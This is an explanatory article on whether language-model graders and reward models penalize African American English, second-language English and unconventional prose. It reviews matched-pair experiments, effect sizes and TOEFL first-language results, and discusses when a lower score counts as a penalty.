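# How Model Graders Score Dialect, Second-Language English and Unconventional Prose

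## What model graders do, and when a lower score is a penalty

A model grader is a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text) that scores or ranks writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) lists Coursera, Khan Academy and Duolingo among the education platforms that have begun to build such grading into their services. AI developers also use model graders to compare their systems and to train new ones.

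Much of the writing that these graders score departs from polished Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most US publishers use. Some of it is in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Some is by people who learned English as a second language (L2), and some is literary prose whose author left out the commas on purpose. If a grader scores such a text lower than a standard version with the same substance, the writer loses marks for no good reason, and a model that trains on the scores may learn to avoid writing that way. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and they depend on what we count as "the same substance" and "no good reason", which are both harder to define than they seem.

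### Prompted judges and reward models

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model, the kind that runs a chatbot, with grading instructions placed before the text. The instructions can be short. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tells the model to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return one whole number with no explanation. Other judges use a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Either way, a developer can read and change the criteria in the prompt. But Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeStealer* that the verdict can shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness in how the model picks its words.

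A *reward model* needs no instructions. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way of making one. For each of many prompts, people, automatic checks or other language models compare two responses and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted probability:

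P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding a hundred to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. A point from one reward model is also not equivalent to a point from another.

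A reward model learns its criteria from training comparisons, not from written instructions. If the people who made those comparisons liked tidy prose, the model will score tidy prose well, whatever else they meant to reward. A developer can't tell an ordinary reward model to ignore spelling, as they can with a prompted judge, though the judge may not do so.

### One score, or a choice between two texts

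Both kinds of grader can score a single text or compare texts side by side. A reward model compares two texts by scoring each and picking the one with the higher score. Side-by-side choices are central to collecting preferences, while grading students' work and giving them feedback require single scores, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes.

Single scores and forced choices usually agree. Sun and colleagues found that the response favoured by a judge's single scores matched its direct choice 88.7% of the time on average. The two can differ when a forced choice magnifies a slight preference. For example, a judge that slightly prefers the standard version of an essay might give both versions 7 out of 10, but pick the standard one every time it has to choose.

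*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other irrelevant features. Assertive, wordy or flattering phrasing swayed side-by-side choices more than single scores, even though the prompt told the judges to assess only how well a response followed its instructions. The judges also avoided ties between responses of matched quality, which some prompts encourage. The side-by-side prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows a tie only if the two responses are indistinguishable, so it rules out ties between versions of a paragraph in different dialects.

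Training turns a score into a reward by comparing it with other scores. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) test two kinds of grade for short fiction. In both cases, the *writing model* (the model in training) produces several drafts for one prompt and a judge grades them. The grade is either a rubric score between 0 and 1 or the share of the other drafts that a draft beats in side-by-side comparisons. The training program subtracts the group's average from each grade, then makes drafts above the average more likely in future and drafts below it less likely. With grades of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the last draft gets −0.1, so training makes everything in it less likely. A reward model can also supply the grades. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write Chinese greetings, separately using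 a prompted judge that returned 0 or 1 and a reward model that returned a number on a continuous scale.

### Three kinds of writing

AAE has its own grammatical rules and is not standard English with mistakes in it. In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take AAE into account when teaching Standard English, and a national argument followed. The next month, the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English".

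Work on graders often returns to a few of the rules, including habitual "be". "My aunt be cooking when I get home" means that she is usually cooking at that hour. To say that she is cooking now, a speaker might say "My aunt cooking". According to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, speakers can use this "be" to say that baptismal pools are generally behind the choir stands, but not to say it of one particular pool, because a single pool stays in place rather than being there repeatedly.

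Another rule concerns the copula, the linking verb "be". Speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "They late" or "She my cousin". They do not leave out "am", according to ORAAL's reference site *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, so "I late" is as wrong in AAE as in SAE. AAE also has negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation, so "Nobody told me nothing" means that nobody told me anything. ORAAL adds that other vernacular kinds of English do the same.

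A grader that treats "They late" as an error is applying the rules of one variety of English to a sentence in another. Graders will encounter such sentences because many African American students use African American English in academic tasks as well as in conversation, according to the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers.

Second-language English is a looser category, because its features depend on the writer's first language (L1) and on how much English the writer has learned. One learner might write, "In my country is common that grandmother lives with the family." The sentence lacks a subject and an article, and a teacher could mark both. A more advanced learner might write, "In my country, many grandmothers live with their families. This is good for the children. It is also good for the grandmothers." This has no errors, but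 the words are common and the sentences are short and plain. A fluent native writer might have written, "Where I grew up, grandmothers rarely live alone, and everyone is better off for it." A grader could mark down the first learner for errors and the second for a narrow repertoire. An experiment on errors is little evidence of how graders treat a narrow repertoire. The non-native answers that Jadhav and colleagues wrote for their test contain misused articles and phrases like "2x is becoming 8", so they are evidence only about English with errors.

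Unconventional style is a deliberate departure from the norms of edited prose. For example:

> Phone again. Let it. Rain on the sill and the soup going cold and who would it be but him.

A standard version might read:

> The phone rang again, and she let it ring. Rain was falling on the sill, the soup was going cold, and the caller could only be him.

The writer of the fragments could have written full sentences but chose not to. The learner who drops an article usually hasn't chosen to, and the AAE speaker who says "They late" is following the grammar of AAE. These categories can overlap. A novel narrated in AAE, for example, is both a text in AAE and unconventional by the norms of most publishing.

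### Matched pairs and the score gap

Real essays by different groups of writers differ in argument and effort as well as language, so comparing their average scores cannot isolate the effect of language. Researchers therefore use *matched pairs*, in which two texts are meant to say the same thing and differ only in language variety or style.

The way the pairs are made can affect the scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on AAE with two sets of pairs. The first comes from running 1,843 items from an existing benchmark through programs that apply AAE grammar rules and then respell words to reflect AAE pronunciation. In earlier checks of those programs, three AAE speakers found each grammar rule's output acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only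 3.01 for naturalness. A grader might therefore mark down such a text because it reads oddly, not because it is AAE. The second set avoids this problem because its 2,365 pairs start from AAE that people wrote or spoke, mostly tweets, each with a standard version by a human translator. But tweets are unlike the responses that reward models normally score, and they come with no prompt.

Given a pair, the *score gap* is

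gap = r(standard) − r(variant)

where r is now the score from either kind of grader. A positive gap means that the standard version scored higher. Here are five invented pairs from a judge that scores out of 10:

| Pair | Standard | Variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The average gap is 5/5 = 1 point. Since a point means different things to different graders, researchers also report an effect size, Cohen's d. For paired data the usual version, which Lakens's primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls d_z, is

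d = average gap / standard deviation of the gaps

The five gaps differ from their average by 0, −1, 1, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of pairs) gives 0.5, and the square root of that is about 0.71. So d = 1/0.71, or about 1.41.

d measures the average gap in units of the gaps' spread, not in points on the grading scale. A d of 1.41 is therefore not necessarily a large deduction, even though anything above 0.8 is conventionally called a large effect. If every gap in the table were a tenth of its size, the average would fall to 0.1 points, but the spread would shrink with it and d would still be 1.41. If the average stayed at 1 point but the gaps varied widely, say 4, −2, 3, −1 and 1, d would be only 0.39. A large d means that the grader favours the standard version consistently, but it doesn't measure by how many points.

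In the essay results of Jadhav and colleagues, the model with the larger d took off fewer points. Llama 3.3 deducted an average of 1.35 points out of 10 for non-native phrasing and Qwen 2.5 deducted 0.90, so a student would be better off with Qwen. But Qwen's d is 2.92 and Llama's is 2.30, because Llama's deductions varied more. The scores were whole numbers and there were twenty essays, so Qwen's figures fit a grader that took exactly one point off eighteen essays and nothing off the other two.

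How much a dialect gap matters depends on how far apart the grader scores strong and weak essays. Malik and colleagues make a similar comparison for a related problem. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, but no reward model will give them exactly the same score. Malik and colleagues therefore check whether the model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Similarly, a dialect gap of half a point is minor if the grader puts four points between a strong essay and a weak one, and serious if it puts one.

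### When a lower score is proper

Whether a score gap is a penalty depends on the task. If an exam tests command of SAE, "They late" should lose marks, much as Spanish would in a French exam. Deducting those marks is not anti-AAE. The Linguistic Society of America resolution that defended AAE also affirmed the benefits of acquiring Standard English, and a test of Standard English has to measure whether people have acquired it.

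A deduction is also proper when the change obscures the meaning. If a learner's sentence could mean two things and the argument depends on which one is meant, the argument is less clear. But clarity varies with the reader. Readers who know AAE have no trouble with "My aunt be cooking when I get home." If a grader takes it to mean that she is cooking now, the grader has misread it, and the marks lost for clarity are not the writer's fault. Prompts that list "clarity" as a criterion without specifying a reader leave it unclear whose understanding counts.

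A lower score is a *penalty* when the stated criterion is argument, content or literary merit, but the grader takes marks off for language variety or style anyway. Penalties are clearest when the instructions exclude style. A judge prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) bars writing style from influencing the verdict unless a rubric explicitly includes it. Jadhav and colleagues told their judges not to deduct for grammar, spelling, punctuation, informal language or non-standard English. If the paired texts really match, any consistent score gap under that prompt is a penalty by the task's own terms.

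Most rubrics reward standard language under one criterion and something else under the next. A university rubric in *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) scores creative writing out of ten on each of ten criteria. One covers spelling, grammar, punctuation, paragraphing and formatting, and another covers originality. A story with careless punctuation can properly lose points on the first. If it also loses five points for originality because of the same missing commas, those five are a penalty, and the total out of 100 will not show it. Formal criteria can account for much of the gap between two totals. In a comparison of model-written and student essays in Korean, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) traced 44.7% of an 18.35-point gap to two formal criteria. Scores on separate criteria are therefore much better evidence of a penalty than totals are.

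### Why a sum is easier to match than a story

We have assumed so far that the two texts in a pair are equal in substance. This is easy to ensure for a math problem. "Take 3 from each side, so x is 7" and "We take 3 from both the side, then x is becoming 7" use the same step and reach the same answer, and we can check that answer without considering the prose.

It is harder to tell whether a lower score is a penalty when the answer is an essay. Jadhav and colleagues found gaps near zero in most of their programming conditions and statistically significant gaps in all six of their essay conditions. They conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective, which may well be right. But slang can make an argument vaguer as well as less formal, so some of the essay gap could be a fair response to vagueness. The mathematics results are also weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because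 both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the answers, which left little room for a gap.

Even a single sentence of AAE may have no exact match in standard English. A standard version of "My aunt be cooking when I get home" needs a word like "usually" to keep the habitual meaning.

The problem is harder in fiction, because style is part of the substance. The two versions of the phone passage report the same events, but in the fragments "Let it" is the woman's thought as she has it, while "She let it ring" is someone else's report of her decision. A reader who prefers one version is judging its literary merit, which is a fiction grader's job. So a one-point gap between the two might be a penalty for using fragments at all, or a sound opinion about these particular fragments. Rubrics do not resolve this. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a fiction rubric that lists narrative voice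 and writing mechanics separately, but when a narrator speaks in dialect, the same words are evidence for both.

It also matters which version is the original. Stripping the punctuation from a conventional story makes it unconventional for no literary reason, so the new version may deserve its lower score. But tidying up a good experimental story removes something its author put there for a reason. The tidy version should then score lower, so a grader that scores both versions equally could still be penalizing the experimental one.

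For fiction, then, the benchmark should be the gap between the scores that skilled human readers give the same pair on the same scale, not zero. If they score the standard version half a point higher and the grader scores it two points higher, the penalty is about a point and a half.

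## Scores for African American English

In the most detailed test of model graders on AAE, Mire and colleagues ran both their sets of matched pairs through 17 reward models. Every model favoured the SAE version when programs had converted it into AAE, but when the AAE came from people, more models favoured AAE than SAE. How much weight each result deserves depends on what the programs do to a sentence.

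### Turning a benchmark into AAE by rule

The first set is drawn from RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models. Each item has a prompt and two replies, one of them labelled as better. Some labels are based on human judgments, and others on the assumption that a strong model's reply is better than a weak model's. Mire and colleagues kept 1,843 of the 2,985 items, removing those that contained computer code because changing a word in a program can break it.

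Two programs then rewrote every prompt and reply. The first, VALUE, applies ten rules of AAE grammar. It drops the linking verb and the possessive ending from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", which leaves "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Other rules add a second negative ("I cannot provide you with no information") or replace "there are" with "it is". The second, PhonATe, applies ten rules of pronunciation and respells words to match, so "the owner of the device" becomes "deh owner of deh device".

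AAE speakers had validated both programs, but on easier material. For VALUE, three speakers judged individual changes in more than 2,500 pairs of sentences, and they accepted 91.4% of the changes made by even the least accurate rule. But a long reply contains many changes. If ten changes each have a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, and the errors are independent, all ten will be acceptable only about 41% of the time. The linguistics students who rated PhonATe saw social media posts, where phonetic spelling is common, rather than encyclopedic explanations of subjects like identity theft.

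Some of the output is very strange. The explanation of identity theft now mentions "date of buth" and "other tops of financial crimes", where "tops" stands for "types". A refusal that began "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means the speaker can't fulfill any request. And "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", with nothing to separate the 9 from the answer.

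### Results on the rewritten benchmark

Mire and colleagues first measured accuracy, the share of items on which a reward model scores the better reply higher. Accuracy averaged about 78% on the original items and 74% on the AAE versions. Every model lost between 1 and 7 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

This result appears to mean that reward models are worse at telling good replies from bad ones in AAE. It is not a score gap between dialects, because both replies in each comparison had gone through the same programs. The lower accuracy could hurt AAE speakers even if the models had no preference between dialects. For example, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal to reveal a partner's PIN when the item was in SAE, but preferred the reply "1234" in the AAE version.

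No grammar or spelling rule can change "1234", but the refusal had gained two instances of "deh" and lost two verbs and two possessive endings, so the model was comparing an untouched reply with an altered one. Mire and colleagues list eight items on which a model switched to the wrong reply. In two, the wrong reply was a bare number, and in two more it was a one-line refusal that the programs had barely changed. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be another form of dialect penalty, in which the reply with more alterations loses whether or not it is better.

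The second test directly compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions of the same replies. All 17 models, which differ in size, training data and design, scored the SAE versions higher on average. The effect sizes (d) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, with a mean of 0.68. If these are paired effect sizes and the gaps follow a bell curve, the SAE version would score higher in about 67% of pairs with the least biased model and about 85% with the most biased.

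The third test varied the dialect of the prompt. Someone who writes to a chatbot in AAE could get an answer in AAE or in SAE, and a reward model's scores help to determine which kind of answer the chatbot learns to give. All 17 models scored the SAE reply higher. The d for answering in AAE ran from −0.34 to −0.85, where a negative number means that the AAE reply scored lower. (Whether AAE speakers want replies in AAE is a separate matter.)

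The preference for an SAE reply was only slightly stronger after SAE prompts (average d of 0.62) than after AAE prompts (0.57), so writing the prompt in AAE did very little to make an AAE reply more acceptable. This adds less evidence of bias than it seems to, though, because the replies came from the same programs as before, and a model that marks down "deh" will probably do so after any prompt.

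### Results on human-made pairs

The second set consists of 2,019 tweets and 346 texts from other online sources and transcribed speech, each with a standard version by a human translator. It could only go through the test of the direct score gap, because it has no prompts and no labels for better and worse replies. Here the models disagreed with one another:

| | Rule-made pairs | Human-made pairs |
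|---|---|---|
| Range of d | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average d | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Models that favour SAE | 17 | 6 |
| Models that favour AAE | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |

Ten of the 17 models had only tiny preferences, with d between −0.2 and 0.2 (0.2 is the conventional threshold for a small effect). A few had larger ones. On the same assumptions as before, the model with a d of −0.65 would score the AAE version higher in about 74% of pairs, and the model with a d of 0.34 would score the standard version higher in about 63%.

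A model's result on one set also doesn't reliably predict its result on the other. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the smallest preference for SAE on the rule-made pairs and the largest on the human-made ones. A developer who used the rule-made pairs to find the fairest reward model would have picked the one that most favoured SAE over real AAE.

The lean towards AAE comes from the five of the 17 models that use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Four of the five favoured AAE, three of them more strongly than any of the other 12 models did. Those 12 are conventional reward models, which output a score directly. Five of them favoured SAE, five favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. The average d across the 12 was about 0.02.

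A DPO model's score for a text is the logarithm of how many times more likely the text is under the trained model than under a reference model. The score sums contributions from every word, so length can affect it. If preference training has made tweet-like text less likely in general, each extra word lowers the score. Translators add a word when they restore a missing "is", so the AAE version could score higher just because it is shorter. Mire and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, the safest reading of the human-made pairs is that conventional reward models share no preference in either direction.

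Instead of sorting texts into two dialects, Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how AAE-like each text was, then correlated that estimate with the reward. In the human-made set, nine models gave lower scores to more AAE-like texts and eight gave higher ones, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.38. (In one sentence they describe a negative correlation as favouring AAE, but they interpret it correctly in the caption to the figures.) They suggest that this result partly bridges the gap between the two sets, but the evidence is weak because nine against eight is close to an even split. The correlation also compares texts on different subjects, so a model that marks down swearing, for example, could seem to be marking down AAE.

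### Why the two sets disagree

The reward models may give the programs' AAE lower scores because it is bad AAE. The classifier's estimates of how AAE-like a text is, on a scale from 0 to 1, give some support for this. They averaged 0.39 for the AAE tweets and similar texts, and 0.19 for the human translations of those texts into standard English. The better replies in the benchmark averaged 0.06 before the programs rewrote them and 0.10 afterward, so the programs' AAE scored as less AAE-like than the translators' standard English.

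Much of that is due to subject matter. The classifier was trained on tweets and census data on the neighbourhoods they came from, so it will rate a formal explanation of identity theft as unlike AAE whatever dialect it is written in. But the rule-made pairs have much larger score gaps than the human-made pairs, even though they differ by only 0.04 on this scale and the human-made pairs differ by 0.20. If reward models were simply penalizing AAE, we would expect the human-made pairs to have the larger score gaps.

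By contrast, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work to argue that synthetic AAE understates the effect of real dialect on language models. Its example is a real tweet containing "But I ain't doing no dishes", for which five of six models preferred the SAE version. The two findings may be compatible. A program that applies a few grammar rules could produce text that a model handles more easily than a real tweet, while one that also respells half the words could produce text that looks broken. Mire and colleagues used both programs together, so their scores can't separate the effect of grammar from that of spelling.

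They also can't separate the effect of one grammar rule from that of another. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for a different task, answering questions in various dialects. Three features explained most of the models' loss of accuracy in several of those dialects: "y'all", the missing linking verb, and "it" in place of "there". The last two are among the changes that VALUE makes. A reward model could be reacting mainly to a couple of constructions that make a sentence hard to parse, as in "divided ba 9 5", and hardly at all to the rest of AAE grammar.

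The human-made pairs are also flawed. The reward models score them with an empty prompt, although reward models learn to score replies to prompts, and Mire and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this is unclear. A tweet is also an odd reply in either dialect. If the scores for such texts were mostly noise, d would be close to zero even for a model that is biased against AAE in normal use. But noise alone would not produce a d of −0.65 or 0.34 over 2,365 pairs, so at least some of the models are responding to a real difference between the versions.

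That difference may not be due to dialect. The 346 texts that are not from the tweet collection come from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone & dats thee ONLY shit WRK." The human translator's standard version supplies the missing verbs, but it also drops the swear word, the ampersand and the capitals on four words. A reward model could score the standard version higher for any of those reasons. These changes should mostly help the standard version, which makes it more striking that so many models didn't score it higher.

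A fairly cheap experiment would help explain the large gaps. Researchers could run the standard translations of the tweets through VALUE and PhonATe, then score the resulting rule-made AAE alongside the human AAE and the standard translations. If the rule-made version scored far below the human one, unnatural text would be the main cause of the gaps. If the two scored about the same, the cause would lie in the tweets or the empty prompts. Mire and colleagues instead call for AAE speakers to write pairs in the usual format of prompts and replies, which would provide better evidence but cost more.

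The results from rule-made text are good evidence that reward models penalize that particular rewriting, but much weaker evidence that they penalize AAE as people write it. Newer methods may produce text closer to what people write. In *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (2026), annotators comparing dialect texts for naturalness preferred a new method's output to that of earlier methods 98% of the time.

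### Math answers from students

Students are more likely to be graded by a prompted judge than by a reward model. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, tested a prompted judge on real schoolwork. They searched ASSISTments, an online homework platform, for written explanations with any of four grammatical features: negative concord, habitual "be", "done" for "did", and verbs that don't agree with their subjects, as in "you is". The platform doesn't record students' race, so they chose schools with many African American students. They found 394 answers from 75 schools, most of them in the South.

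For each answer, a researcher made a control version by changing only the AAE feature that had led to the answer's selection. "He done more than Andre" became "He did more than Andre". Everything else stayed the same, including spelling mistakes and other features of AAE. GPT-4o then scored both versions from 0 to 4, using a rubric about mathematical understanding.

The originals averaged 1.36 and the controls 1.39. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 points against the originals to 0.09 in their favour. Siedahmed and colleagues note that a loss of even 0.2 points per problem could add up to half a letter grade over an assignment. The result is evidence against a 0.2-point penalty for a single feature.

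This result does not rule out a penalty for AAE as a whole, because many of the controls were still partly in AAE. In one pair, the control only changed "is" to "are", and both versions still had "Why two of my answer" for "The reason two of my answers". There were only 52 examples of habitual "be", the feature a grader seems most likely to misread. The scores were also already low, which left limited room for a deduction.

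The confidence interval is also oddly wide. Comparing two versions of the same answer should give a much narrower interval than comparing unrelated answers, but this one was about 0.11 points on either side, and two unrelated sets of this size and spread would give about 0.12. With an interval this wide, a small, consistent gap could be hard to detect.

At least one control also reversed the student's meaning. The student wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in AAE means that nobody can pay more than $12, but in the control, anyone can. The researcher had treated the negatives as cancelling out, a misreading of AAE that a grader might also make.

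Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which named the four features and told the model not to grade students on their use of AAE. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the controls, and the two sets still did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that scores may have risen because the instruction removed a penalty for dialect features that remained in both sets.

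But the second prompt also changed the rubric, requiring only complete and correct work for full marks, where the first had required "complete explanation or justification." A more lenient rubric could raise everyone's scores even without the instruction about AAE.

A grader that looks only for content may not penalize non-standard grammar. In *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) examined essays in which 307 eighth-graders explained the physics of their roller coaster designs. Their automated tool, PyrEval, did not penalize essays with non-standard writing features. The study does not single out AAE, but like the math answers, it suggests that dialect matters little when the criterion is specific content.

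### Essays and stories

Essays are a harder case, because their graders usually judge the language as well as the content. The main evidence on AAE comes from Ocumpaugh and colleagues, who started with a single essay that New York State's education department had labelled exemplary (*Assessment of Training Data for Asset-based Technology*, 2025). They wrote a second version with simpler words and sentences, then made two more versions of each, one with a little AAE and one with a lot, for six in all.

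This design improves on a simple matched pair because it provides a comparison for the AAE deduction. A half-point deduction for AAE doesn't by itself show whether the grader treats AAE as a serious fault. If the same grader takes off only a quarter of a point when the writing itself gets worse, the AAE deduction is out of proportion. The study's 440 human raters reacted more strongly to the dialect features than to the simpler writing.

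Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano (2025), in *Language Models and Dialect Differences*, gave ChatGPT manipulated essays, apparently from the same set, that human raters had already evaluated. Siedahmed and colleagues, whose team included Ocumpaugh, report that the chatbot's scores were slightly less biased than the human ones. At a lower temperature (the setting for randomness in the model's choice of words), it consistently scored weak essays below good essays in AAE, as it should. But elsewhere in their paper, Siedahmed and colleagues write that GPT reacted more strongly to AAE than to a bad essay. Both statements could be true if they refer to different temperatures, or if one refers to feedback and the other to scores. The paper doesn't give a point difference for either.

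ChatGPT's written feedback was worse than its scores. It misidentified parts of speech in the sentences it criticized, and it singled out sentences with AAE features. These problems lessened but did not disappear when the prompt described those features and included an instruction to treat the essays as if students had been asked to write in their own voice.

These results suggest that a prompted judge can penalize AAE in an essay, and that the judge's settings and instructions affect how much. They don't show how common or large the penalty is. An essay on another topic or by another student might get a different result, and essays by students who write in AAE would differ from an exemplary SAE essay with AAE features added. The models are also several generations old.

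Two 2026 papers study related questions, but neither tests how models grade essays written in African American English (AAE). *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) studies the feedback that language models give on student essays, but it varies what the model is told about the student, not the dialect of the essay. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses matched tweets in different dialects, but its models score the person who wrote the tweet, not the writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave AAE writers lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones, and the bias grew when the models were given both versions together. A model with these biases might well apply them when grading essays.

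As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare a model grader's scores for the same story in AAE and in SAE, or its scores for stories in AAE with those of readers who know the variety. Almost all of the direct evidence concerns tweets, short answers and chatbot replies. A tweet may contain only one or two features of AAE, while a novel's narrator can use the whole grammar for three hundred pages. A grader might penalize the dialect less as the book goes on, or take off marks on every page.

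Researchers can't easily use a language model to write the missing AAE versions. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared AAE from three models with interviews and tweets from people who speak it. They found that the models' usage differed substantially from the speakers' in many cases. A long AAE story good enough to test a grader will probably have to come from a writer who speaks AAE.

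## Scores for second-language English

Research on second-language English uses thousands of essays by real learners as well as matched pairs. Much of the apparent conflict in its results comes from differences in how each team changed the language. One team added non-native phrasing to short essays, and two models scored them about a point lower out of ten. Scores from six newer models hardly changed when another team rewrote research papers in correct but plainer English.

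### Short essays with visible errors

Jadhav and colleagues wrote 20 math questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 essay prompts on social topics, with a good answer to each in standard academic English. They then rewrote each answer three ways. One version had grammar errors, such as misspellings, missing articles and run-on sentences. Another was informal, with slang and contractions. The third had non-native phrasing, with misused articles, unexpected prepositions and expressions that read like word-for-word translations. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored all 240 texts from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style.

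On the essays, the average deductions were:

| Rewrite | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

These deductions are large relative to the researchers' own scores for the 60 answers, which ranged only from 7 to 10. Llama's 1.35-point deduction for non-native phrasing is nearly half that range.

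Llama's deductions for informal language were also very uniform. Its scores were whole numbers, so an average deduction of 1.90 with an effect size (d) of 4.25 means that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. We would expect more variation if the slang had made some arguments vaguer than others, so Llama seems to have applied a standard deduction for informal tone.

Non-native phrasing lowered scores two to three times as much as grammar errors did. The models may penalize English that sounds foreign more than English that is careless, or the non-native rewrites may have contained more errors. Jadhav and colleagues don't report how many errors each kind of rewrite contained.

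In their results, Qwen deducted less than Llama for every kind of rewrite, but the difference was proportionally smallest for non-native phrasing. This doesn't support their suggestion that Qwen's more multilingual training may make it more lenient toward such phrasing.

In math and programming, only one of the twelve deductions was statistically significant. Qwen took 0.40 points off math answers with non-native phrasing (p = 0.017). This could be chance, because twelve independent tests of a fair grader would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time.

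*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) similarly found that, with enough training data, models scoring short answers to 21 science questions did not distort the score gap between English learners and other students. The models learned from human scores, so this shows only that they reproduced the gap in those scores, which may itself have been unfair.

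The essay result rests on 20 essays that the researchers wrote, rewrote and scored themselves. They gave one score to each question rather than to each rewrite, so no independent reader checked that an essay with non-native phrasing still made the same argument. The paper's sample rewrites all come from math, so readers can't check the essays either. Real learners also make fewer errors as they improve, but the researchers applied the same kinds of change to every answer. The experiment is good evidence that two widely used models can penalize non-native phrasing heavily in an essay, even when told not to, but much weaker evidence of how many marks a real learner would lose.

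### TOEFL essays and first languages

Essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for people who speak another first language, are a different kind of evidence because a model should take marks off for errors in English. The fairness question is whether it gives the same score to equally good essays by speakers of different first languages.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 further trained on 480 human-scored TOEFL essays. The test set was a separate public collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. At least two trained raters had scored each essay on a five-point scale, but the collection gives only the band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gemma scored the essays in half-point steps. Its scores fell in the same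 band as the human scores for 78% of the essays, and all but two of the rest were only one band out.

Gayed then compared essays within the same human band. Writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish scored higher on average than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band.

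These gaps are smaller than one half-point step, but they are enough to put many essays in a different band. Of the essays that human raters had put in the high band, Gemma gave the same band to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays they had put in the low band, Gemma raised about half of the European group's to medium, but only about a third of the East Asian group's.

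Unequal training data doesn't explain the pattern. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet Gemma scored Korean speakers below the average for their bands and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote more of the training essays than any other group, and Gemma scored them below average too.

Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be detecting real differences between essays in the same band. The high band includes essays that earned a 4 or a 5, so if German speakers in that band mostly earned 5s and Japanese speakers mostly earned 4s, an accurate grader would give the German speakers higher scores. Alternatively, the model may be biased, responding to habits from a writer's first language, such as a way of organizing an argument or a characteristic error, that the scoring guide doesn't treat as important.

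Gayed's figures for individual languages somewhat support the explanation that doesn't involve bias. In this table, the offset is how many standard deviations the model's scores for a group are above or below the average for essays that human graders put in the same band.

| First language | Essays in the high band (human raters) | Model's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
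| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

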